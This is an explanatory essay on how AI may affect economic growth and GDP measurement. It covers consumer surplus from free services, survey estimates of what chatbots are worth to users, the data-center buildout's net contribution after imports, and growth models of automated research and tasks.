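Over a longer period, even the computer boom is hard to see in the growth rate. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, to nearly 20 times its starting level, as Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist asks whether someone in 1970 who knew that computing would become 100 million times cheaper would have predicted that growth would stay at 2 percent.

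One explanation is that new technologies do not raise the growth rate. Each makes some things cheaper, those things shrink as a share of the economy, and growth continues as before. If AI is like them, it will also make some things cheaper without raising the growth rate.

Another is that growth would have slowed without them. Jones calls this the pessimistic view of AI, since AI might be the latest great idea that lets growth of 2 percent continue for a while longer. The argument depends on ideas getting harder to find. Jones (2025) writes it as

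economic growth = research productivity × research effort

If each researcher contributes half as much to growth as before, a country needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. American research effort has risen greatly while growth has not, so research productivity must have fallen.

However, the fall follows from the definition and does not show why growth stayed the same. The numbers would be identical if researchers were as good at finding ideas as before but were spread across more products, as in some of the growth models Trammell discusses.

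History gives some support to the view that great inventions kept growth up. Bresnahan and Gordon note that American productivity grew faster between about 1920 and 1965 than at any other time, while cars, aircraft, electric machinery, plastics and antibiotics were spreading. Growth slowed after 1973, and Nordhaus suggested in 1982 that the world was running out of new ideas, just as Texas had run out of oil. Growth rose again in the late 1990s while another major technology spread. This pattern suggests that new technologies raise growth at least for a while.

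Long-run growth need not stay at 2 percent. In Fouquet and Pearson's figures, British income per person was the same in 1850 as in 1711. It then grew about 1.5 percent a year until 1900, 1.1 percent until 1950 and 2.3 percent until 2000. Something raised British growth permanently above zero in the nineteenth century, and new technology is the obvious candidate. Steady American growth since 1870 is good evidence that one more important invention need not change the trend, but weaker evidence that nothing could.

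Mismeasurement could also explain why the trend looks so flat. Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether people would rather spend $1,000 from the Sears catalogue of 1893, at 1893 prices, or from the catalogue of 1993. Official indexes show prices rising more than tenfold over that century, but Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would say the cost of living rose three, five or seven times. If it rose fivefold, official figures understated growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. But a constant error of that size would turn a steady 2 percent into a steady 2.7 percent, so the errors would have had to grow over time to hide an acceleration.

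The two explanations of the trend have different implications for AI, even if measured growth stays at 2 percent. If AI kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have fallen to 1 percent, the economy after 20 years would be about 22 percent larger than it would have been without AI. That is a growth effect for as long as it lasts, but a chart of growth over time would show no change from the past trend.

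### Why AI may not follow the pattern

Light never took much more than 2 percent of British income in these figures, and information technology has peaked at about 4 percent of American value added. Both would be good comparisons for AI if it only made software cheap, but it could make labor cheap in many sectors at once. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work alone makes up about a third of the economy, so farming in 1900 is a closer match in size.

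The farming comparison depends on where the displaced workers go. People who left farms found factory and office jobs that tractors could not do. If AI can also do the jobs that displaced office workers would move into, those workers would add less to output, though the AI would still add to it. Liu et al. (2025) expect AI to shift demand toward occupations with lower pay and less education because it mainly replaces cognitive tasks, in sharp contrast to the technologies of the past two centuries.

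AI might also spread faster. Electric light did not become cheaper than gas in Britain until the 1920s, more than 40 years after the bulb was invented, and it needed a new network of power stations and wires. AI reaches most users through computers and networks they already have. Firms still have to reorganize their work around it, which is one reason Jones expects the effects to take decades.

AI may differ most from these earlier technologies in its effect on research. Better light let scientists work in the evening and computers did their calculations, but people still had to come up with most of the ideas. If AI could do that too, it would speed up improvements in every other sector, including those where productivity has barely grown. Jones and Tonetti's simulations give very different results depending on the precedent used. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American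 business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If it automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry automated its own work, growth accelerates without limit by about 2060.

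## Free goods and the benefits GDP leaves out

A free good adds almost nothing to real GDP growth, which is sometimes correct. When a chatbot is free, people use it until another question isn't worth the trouble of typing, so another billion free questions should add almost nothing to measured growth. Users might have paid a lot for their first few questions, but GDP includes that value only if people once bought them at a high price and statisticians tracked the price as it fell. Economists call the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay consumer surplus.

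### When a paid service becomes free

Suppose a million people each pay $20 a month for a service that is worth $100 a month to them. GDP includes the $240 million a year they spend. Each subscriber also gets $80 a month in value beyond what they pay, and this consumer surplus totals $960 million a year. If the service then becomes free, recorded spending on it falls to zero and the surplus rises to $1.2 billion a year.

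The effect on real GDP depends on whether the price index includes the fall in price, and on what the people who ran the service do next. Suppose the whole economy produced $10 billion a year, so the service made up 2.4 percent of it. The table shows the percentage change in GDP.

| | Nominal GDP | Real GDP, price fall recorded | Real GDP, price fall missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff make $240 million of other things | 0 | +2.4 | 0 |
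| The staff make nothing else | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

Real GDP is sensible in both rows if the price index records the price fall. If the staff move to other work, people have as much of the service as before and $240 million more of everything else. If the staff do nothing, output is unchanged, and the users gain $240 million while the company's owners and workers lose the same amount of income. An index that misses the price fall counts the service as if it had disappeared, and understates growth by 2.4 percentage points in both cases.

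That error depends only on what people used to pay, not on how much they valued the service. The table omits the original $960 million of surplus because subscribers already had it before the price changed. To include it, statisticians would have had to treat the launch of the service as a fall in price from just over $100, where nobody would buy, to $20. Economists call the higher figure the reservation price, and it is hard to estimate because nobody ever pays it.

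### What else goes missing

GDP leaves out the surplus on a new good's first units even when the good has a price, and it leaves out the good's entire value if the good is free from the start. If the service in the example had launched at a price of zero, GDP would never have recorded any of the $1.2 billion.

Advertising pays for many free services, though not Wikipedia, and firms' spending on advertisements enters GDP indirectly, through the prices of what they sell. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, which is a poor measure of how much those people value the video or search result next to it.

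GDP misses quality gains when a product improves and statisticians record only its price. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cameras in phones. To illustrate with made-up prices, a person who replaces both devices every year buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone in the first year. In the second year, a $300 phone includes an equally good camera, so the person no longer buys a separate one. Spending falls by $200 and consumer surplus rises by $200, so GDP falls even though the consumer is better off, unless statisticians adjust the phone's price for the improvement. American statisticians had long made such adjustments for computers but began making them for smartphones only in January 2018.

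Work can also move from the market into the home. A family that paid an accountant $300 for its tax return might now do it in an hour with a free chatbot. The $300 drops out of GDP, which counts neither the family's time nor the free tool. The accountant still charges the same, so even a perfect index of market prices would not fall. Trammell notes the same problem with cooking, which adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home, and cites a proposal by Hulten and Nakamura for an expanded GDP that would include such work.

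To fill any of these gaps, statisticians would have to find prices for things that nobody buys.

### Paying people to give things up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the estimated value of new and free goods to ordinary GDP. Researchers estimate this value by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a good. The answer directly measures consumer surplus. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 should accept $80 to give it up, because giving it up also saves the $20. If the service became free, the same person should ask for $100.

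In their main experiment, each of 2,885 American Facebook users made a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. The researchers promised to carry out one choice in every 200, and they could check remotely whether people had logged in. Because any choice might be carried out, participants had no reason to exaggerate how much they valued Facebook.

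The median user wanted about $42 a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million users, that comes to $102 billion, roughly half a percent of American GDP in 2017. Including this value in GDP would have raised growth by 0.05 percentage points a year from 2003 to 2017. A second method, which also uses an estimate of the reservation price, gives 0.11 points.

The second figure depends heavily on how the reservation price is estimated. The researchers drew a straight line through the answers, leaving out the offers of $1 and $1,000, and got $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. Including those two offers raises the price to $8,126, and growth including Facebook comes to 2.20 percent a year instead of the official 1.83 percent. But more than a fifth of the participants would not give up Facebook even for $1,000 a month, which is hard to take literally. A rule of thumb from earlier research on a breakfast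 cereal gives a price of $780 and growth of 1.84 percent. By these estimates, Facebook added anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

In a smaller experiment, 213 students at a Dutch university named the lowest sum they would accept to give up their phone cameras for a month. The researchers chose one student in 50 by lottery and, if that student's bid succeeded, sealed the camera with signed tape. The median sum was about €68, though the plausible range runs from €34 to €137. One manufacturer sold a set of front and back cameras for about €70, so by this estimate a month's use was worth about as much to the median student as the full price of the cameras.

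Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some common objections well. People may give free services their attention and personal data, but someone deciding whether to give up Facebook would already take that into account. A free messaging app may destroy the market for paid text messages, but GDP already includes that loss. GDP was designed to measure production, not welfare, so the researchers propose a second measure alongside it.

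GDP-B has a more serious problem with comparisons over long periods. It includes the surplus from Facebook but not from radio or television, because nobody ran these experiments when radio and television were new. Adding surplus only for recent inventions makes recent growth look faster than past growth, even if the older inventions were worth more. GDP-B is more useful for comparing one year with the next when researchers ask the same questions in both.

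### What chatbots are worth to their users

Several of the same researchers have now done this for AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
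| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 (millions) | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The newest estimate, in Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the growth up to March came from people valuing the tools more. Between March and July the average value fell slightly, and the total rose only because the number of users grew.

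The $172 billion total depends heavily on a small group of users. In the March survey, 12 percent of users refused to give up AI even for $500. The researchers count each of them as valuing it at $500 a month, so they contribute $60 to the mean of $124.50, or nearly half. If every user valued AI as much as the median user, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total, and some people probably do value these tools at far more than $500 a month. But nobody in this survey stood to lose access, so their answers had no consequences.

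The choice of average also affects comparisons. The $102 billion figure for Facebook uses the median, and by the same measure AI in March 2026 was worth less than a sixth as much to Americans as Facebook was in 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers get most of the benefit from AI, because the surplus far exceeds the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these tools in 2025. With the median, the surplus is about the same size as the spending.

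Other problems could push the estimate either way. It multiplies a monthly value by twelve, but people may want much more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a whole year, though for Facebook the value of a year was closer to ten times the value of a month. Almost half of the users surveyed also used AI for work. If someone would refuse $500 because AI does part of their job, the benefit may already be counted in GDP through their employer's output.

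How people use AI at home suggests that some of its benefit is outside GDP. Most ChatGPT messages are not for work, according to OpenAI data in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*. The study behind that article, *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, uses browsing records from American home devices between 2021 and 2024. Households that adopted AI spent substantially more time on leisure browsing and as much time as before on productive tasks.

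AI makes people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and travel planning, according to research reported by Stanford University (2026). If people spend as much time on chores as before, they get about two to three times as much done. They may not be two to three times better off, however. If every job seeker sends twice as many applications, for example, the number of jobs stays the same. A better-planned holiday or an extra hour of films is still a benefit, but GDP includes almost none of it. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI's use in household production in their scenarios, because it lies largely outside GDP.

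### Spence's forecast

The Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence expects AI to cause enormous changes that may barely show up in official statistics for years. In an interview with Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don’t*, he predicts better health care and more time for doctors to play golf. He says people will know that something important has happened, but "we won't have data that proves it".

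Spence's reasons include the free goods and quality gains already described. He points out that $1,500 now buys a computer that would have counted as a supercomputer twenty years ago. Khanna adds that economic data treat all $1,500 computers the same, but the American figures adjust for quality.

GDP can miss improvements in health care and education because the national accounts value much of the output of governments and nonprofit organizations at what it costs to produce. If pupils at a public school learn twice as much with AI tutors, the school's recorded output stays the same. If the school teaches them equally well with half the staff, its recorded output falls by about half. GDP also leaves out leisure, so it would not count any extra free time that doctors gained.

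Spence also expects businesses to adopt AI slowly because they have to change entrenched habits and build systems they trust. GDP could therefore grow slowly at first even if it were measured perfectly. The economist Diane Coyle notes in the Taipei Times (2025) that steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics. Such a delay could come from slow adoption, poor measurement or both.

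### The missing $2.7 trillion

Economists have already had this argument about the internet. American output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015, just as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that growth only appeared to slow because statisticians were missing the benefits of the new products.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. For consumer surplus to account for that gap, it would have to have grown by $8,400 per person between 2004 and 2015, not just reached that level, because GDP has never included consumer surplus and people already had plenty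 of it in 2004.

Most estimates of the internet's value are at least ten times too small to account for the missing output. The largest, which assumes that people's time online has a high monetary value, equals about a third of it. The American Economic Association puts estimates of this kind at close to $1 trillion, or around $3,000 per person.

Syverson also calculated that for mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, output per worker in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise 363 percent in eleven years. Productivity slowed in dozens of other countries too, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used a lot of digital technology.

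His last test used gross domestic income, which adds up everyone's earnings and should in principle equal GDP. If companies were paying workers to make things they gave away, income would exceed recorded output. Income did exceed output, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was booming, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that errors in measuring computer hardware distorted measured productivity more before 2004 than after, because the United States made more of that hardware then. Correcting the errors would therefore make the slowdown look worse. Together these studies are strong evidence that the slowdown was real, even though the internet brought benefits that GDP missed.

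The same conclusion seems to hold so far for consumer chatbots. Measured growth is too low only to the extent that the missing benefits increase, and the estimated surplus from AI rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. For measured growth to be a full percentage point too low, the missing benefits would have to increase by roughly $300 billion every year. If the surplus kept growing at 58 percent a year, its annual increase would reach that amount in about four years, but from March to July the surplus grew at an annual rate of only about 20 percent.

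Syverson's argument about industries is much weaker for AI. It works because digital industries were a small part of the economy, so their hidden growth had to be implausibly fast. AI could improve health care, education, law and office work at the same time. An annual measurement error of 3.4 percent across a third of the economy would hide 15 percent of GDP after eleven years. Nobody has shown that errors this large are happening, but they are possible where statisticians value output at cost.

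In a 2026 essay on AI, Syverson himself warns that slow measured growth would not prove that AI is having no effect. He emphasizes the productivity J-curve. If a company pays employees to put up an office building, the accounts record the building as investment. If it pays them to reorganize its work around AI, the accounts record the cost but usually no output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the reorganized company produces more, and because the accounts never recorded the investment, its productivity looks higher than it is. Syverson's earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for other technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, by a total of 10 percent or more.

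American output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small in 2022, but thinks AI may be contributing now. If so, the statistics already include some of the transformation that Spence expects them to miss.

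## Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Building AI raises GDP while the spending lasts, but using it raises GDP for as long as users produce more than they otherwise would. So far, most of the effect economists can find in US data comes from building AI.

Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data center campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and projects that the American buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the railroad or electrification booms.

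### Why imported chips cancel out

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up who buys the output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a $100 billion data center and spends $60 billion of that on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so the project directly adds $40 billion to GDP. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes them and GDP covers only what the country produces, so the imports themselves do not reduce GDP.

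Estimates of the import share differ. Furman assumes that 90 percent of computers, 80 percent of communications equipment and 10 percent of construction are imported. Computing equipment is about two thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, so by Furman's percentages imports would make up a little over 60 percent of the total cost. Furman uses 75 percent for the spending that the AI boom has added, because even more of that went on equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), puts the share at about half. A $100 billion project would add $25 billion to GDP by Furman's figure and about $50 billion by the Federal Reserve paper's.

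Leaving out the imports can be very misleading. Furman calculated that American GDP would have grown only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without data centers and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Many people wrongly concluded from this that AI was all that kept the economy growing. Without the AI boom, companies would also have imported far fewer chips, and some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects.

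*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve note, finds that AI-related investment still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026 after subtracting imports. The net contribution varied widely from quarter to quarter because imports offset much of the investment whenever companies bought a lot of equipment.

### Furman's simulation

In newer work, Furman asked how large the economy would have been without the boom. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff have relied on since 1996. It has 284 equations for households, firms, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data.

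He first extended the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction, and treated everything above it as the AI buildout. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026; about 1 percentage point of that was imported equipment. He then added the extra spending to the model and let everything else respond. When demand rises, for example, the model's Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages homebuilding.

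| Scenario | Effect on GDP (percent) | Effect on unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Buildout and stock-market gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone, end of 2028, if spending holds at 1.6 percent of GDP | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Buildout alone, end of 2028, if spending keeps growing by 0.5 percent of GDP a year | +0.7 | −0.35 |

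The stock market matters because shareholders spend more when share prices rise. The 0.3 percent from the buildout alone works out to little more than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year over the two and a quarter years since the buildout took off.

Others have found larger effects. According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed nearly a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to late 2025, or about 0.4 points, to AI investment. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that investment and stock-market wealth together add more than a point to growth, though it calls the import share an open question. Adding up spending this way probably overstates AI's effect when the economy is near full employment, as Furman thinks it was, because the new projects compete with others for workers and loans.

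There are some signs of this competition. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Factory construction fell 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that weaker housing investment was offsetting the surge in data centers. These declines don't prove that AI crowded out the other projects, since factory construction could have fallen for other reasons.

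Furman says his result comes from "just one model", and it depends on some debatable choices. He thinks the true import share may be above 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller. The old trend is also an uncertain guide to what companies would have spent without AI, and Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines become less reliable over time. Most importantly, the simulation measures only the effects of building the new data centers and of the rise in share prices, and leaves out everything that people produce with those data centers.

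### If the boom ends

In FRB/US, a fall in spending lowers growth about as much as an equal rise increases it. If the buildout stopped and the stock-market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. An economy that would have grown 2 percent a year would grow about 1.5 percent and then 1.75 percent. The boost from the buildout would be temporary, but its end would not cause a recession.

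The estimated effect of a stock market fall on GDP is also fairly small. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents more a year for each additional dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumption by about $80 billion a year, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Econbrowser notes that consumption had been growing 2.5 percent a year, so that cut would not be enough to make GDP shrink.

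But the estimates assume an orderly decline. AI companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits, but in late 2025 their investment began to exceed the cash coming in and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog. If they could not repay it, lenders might cut back on loans to everyone else, and the damage could be much larger than the boost.

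The forecasting firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027, then fall in 2028 and drag down GDP (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). By contrast, Morgan Stanley projects that spending by large and newer cloud companies will rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028, according to a summary of the work by Carollo and colleagues. Even in that forecast, most of the growth in spending comes before 2028.

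### Dearer chips

AI has so far made some things more expensive. In data from the Federal Reserve (2026), one price index for semiconductors rose 28 percent in the year to May 2026, after almost no change the year before. Some of the record spending on data centers therefore went to higher prices for the same chips.

Households are paying more too. Consumer prices for video, audio and computing equipment rose nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for three years, Carollo and colleagues report. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because companies charged for new AI features. These increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. In November, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said that data centers and AI investment were contributing to inflation, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president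 says*.

AI could still lower prices later by making firms more productive, but Carollo and colleagues could not yet see this effect in the data. For now, nominal spending on AI overstates the growth in real investment.

### What happens after the data center opens

When a company buys imported chips, the purchase cancels out of GDP. But once the chips are running in an American data center, the computing they produce is American output for as long as they last.

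Whether total GDP rises then depends on how customers use the AI. Suppose a bank pays $1 billion a year for AI services but keeps the same staff and output. Leaving aside the AI company's own purchases, its value added rises by $1 billion and the bank's falls by $1 billion, so GDP stays the same. If the AI instead lets the bank do its work with 20,000 fewer people, and those people move to jobs where they produce $3 billion a year of other things, GDP is $3 billion higher every year.

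The gain lasts only if someone keeps replacing the equipment. If computing equipment lasted five years, a $41 billion campus would need about $5.5 billion of new equipment a year just to maintain its capacity. GDP does not subtract this wear and tear, so it overstates how much people have left to consume.

Surveys suggest that AI is widely but lightly used. TechInformed reports that at the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. The last figure is so high partly because large firms are more likely to adopt it. But only about a tenth of workers used AI every day, according to Carollo and colleagues, and firms mostly used it in a few departments, such as marketing and finance.

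If those daily users got 10 percent more done and nobody else gained anything, average output per worker would rise by only 1 percent. That would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the three years or so after ChatGPT's launch, an effect that would be hard to distinguish from other changes.

Savings on one task can also be lost when another step is slow, for example when finished code has to wait for testing. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Their firms seemed to benefit more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs.

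### Productivity so far

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small, and that the causes of the recent pickup probably predate generative AI. They think large and lasting effects are likely in the long run. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, though, and productivity has since grown quickly.

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, revised from a first estimate of 3.6 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence because quarterly figures vary widely. Before the revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the whole year at 2.1 percent. The revision would raise that to about 2.4 percent if earlier quarters did not change, barely above the average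 of 2.2 percent since mid-2022.

Even a clear acceleration in output per hour would not show that using AI had caused it. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment and when sales grow faster than hiring. Both were happening in the third quarter, when GDP grew 4.3 percent and employers added only 63,000 jobs a month.

If AI is making its users more productive, productivity should grow fastest in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the high-exposure group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the gap was not new. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

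However, the information sector is an imperfect test of whether using AI raises productivity, because it includes software publishers and cloud companies, which sell AI as well as use it. Its output can grow quickly because other firms are buying AI, even if those firms have not yet benefited from it. A similar acceleration in finance or law would be stronger evidence.

### Rising revenue and falling prices

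AI companies now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Gross output means sales, so it includes the money AI companies pay cloud providers for computing.

AI companies' revenue can grow while the price of a task falls, just as spending on light grew in the nineteenth century while light became cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If companies passed all the savings on to customers, the price of a task would fall by two thirds a year, and revenue would double if customers bought six times as much.

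Customers also move on to harder tasks. A firm that paid $1 for a summary last year may pay $20 this year for an AI agent to write and test a program. The average bill goes up even though both jobs have become cheaper.

To find the growth in AI companies' real output, statisticians have to divide the growth in revenue by the change in price. AI companies usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, but the price per token is a bad measure for this purpose. Soto and colleagues point out that a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish a task.

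Suppose last year's model cost $10 per million tokens and used 100,000 tokens on a task, so the task cost $1. This year's model costs $20 per million tokens but uses only 10,000, so the same task costs $0.20. Meanwhile, revenue doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion.

| Price that statisticians track | Price multiplied by | Real output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly subscription that stays at $20 | 1 | 2 |
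| One million tokens | 2 | 1 |
| One completed task | 0.2 | 10 |

Only the last row describes what customers got, which was ten times as many completed tasks.

A good price index would therefore follow the cost of having particular jobs done to a fixed standard, such as checking a contract or fixing a bug. It would have to allow for failures. If a model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $0.40 on average, plus the time someone spends finding the mistakes. Statisticians would weight the jobs by what customers spend on them and update the weights often, as in a chained index. They would also need the prices that large customers actually pay. Soto and colleagues did not publish a price series because most of that information is private.

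Price changes are harder to measure for jobs that AI could not do last year, because there is no earlier AI price for comparison. If a person charges $200 for a piece of tax advice and AI now provides it for $2, statisticians could record a 99 percent fall in price, but only if the AI's advice is equally good. If they treat the AI's advice as a new product, they record no fall, which is how traditional indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light.

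Only part of the error from a poor price index for AI services would carry through to GDP. When a bank buys AI, an index that understates the AI company's real output also understates the bank's purchases, and so overstates the bank's value added by the same amount. These two errors cancel in GDP, but an error remains when households, governments or foreigners buy the AI directly.

Errors in measuring the prices charged by businesses that use AI could matter more. Soto and colleagues note that official statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if statisticians miss a fall in the price of legal work, for example, lawyers' output could appear to fall.

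## A one-time gain or lasting faster growth

AI can permanently raise the growth rate only through improvements that never run out. A sector's output can become free only once, and machines can take over each human task only once, so these gains eventually end. Research might produce new ideas forever, but they may get harder to find. The best candidate for permanently faster growth is machines that build more machines, though they would still need land and energy.

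### When one sector becomes free

If software became free, the economy would be about 2 percent larger, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and no other changes. Spread over five years, that gain would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that was growing 2 percent a year would grow about 2.4 percent a year for five years and then 2 percent again. GDP would stay about 2 percent above its old path, so this is a level effect.

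Investment makes the gain somewhat larger, but the full gain takes longer to arrive. If people save the same fraction of a higher income, firms gradually acquire more equipment. In the standard growth model that Aghion and colleagues start from, a 2 percent gain in productivity eventually raises output by 3 percent if capital earns a third of income. The extra 1 percent takes decades to arrive, and then growth returns to normal.

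A series of one-time gains can look like lasting faster growth. If another sector of the same size became free every five years, growth would stay at 2.4 percent until the economy ran out of sectors. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that the gains will slow much sooner, with AI raising GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 but by only 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's annual contribution therefore falls by about two thirds after the first decade.

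### When AI speeds up research

A new idea can improve many sectors at once, so it is natural to expect more research to mean faster growth forever. Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of useful ideas, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

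Jones and Tonetti use values equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3. At those values, research effort must grow 3 percent a year for ideas to grow 1 percent a year. Suppose both are growing at these rates when AI doubles research effort overnight, and research effort then continues to grow 3 percent a year.

| Years after research doubles | Growth of ideas (percent a year) | Ideas above their old path (percent) |
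|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 26 |

Growth doubles at once, but researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so growth gradually returns to 1 percent. The stock of ideas ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been.

The algebra is short. The growth of A can be steady only if R^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that

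long-run growth of A = λ × growth of R / β

A one-time jump in research effort R doesn't change how fast R grows afterward, so it has no effect on the long-run growth of A. It does change the level of A. If R becomes m times what it would have been, the growth of A returns to its old rate once A^β has risen by the same factor as R^λ, which leaves A m^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been. With λ/β equal to 1/3, doubling research makes A 1.26 times as high, and a thousand times as much research makes it ten times as high. If income rose in proportion, that tenfold one-time gain would equal about 116 years of growth at 2 percent.

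All this depends on β being above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling research would double the growth rate forever. American research effort has long been rising without faster growth, which suggests that β is positive, though this may be partly because researchers now work on a wider range of products.

AI could have a more lasting effect if it made research effort grow faster year after year. If research effort grew 30 percent a year instead of 3, the stock of ideas would eventually grow 10 percent a year. This is conceivable because companies can add chips much faster than universities can train scientists.

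But research has weak links too. Suppose half of research spending goes to reading, calculation and coding, which AI makes free, and the other half goes to laboratory work and clinical trials, which AI leaves unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, effective research doubles, as in the table, and adding more chips doesn't raise it further. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might accelerate growth or leave it bounded, depending partly on how well automated researchers can work in parallel. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews a recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, but only if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

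### When machines keep taking over tasks

If a share s of the economy becomes free and its workers and equipment move to other tasks, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Done once, this is a level effect. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, however, output grows each year by about

x / (1 − σ)

as long as investment keeps up. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, growth is 2.4 percent a year.

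Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow steadily in this way without any other technological progress. As machines take over tasks, people crowd into those that remain. If 100 workers share 50 tasks and machines take over 25 of them, the number of workers on each remaining task rises from two to four. In their example, workers still earn about two thirds of income, because the tasks they do are essential and have become expensive compared with everything machines make.

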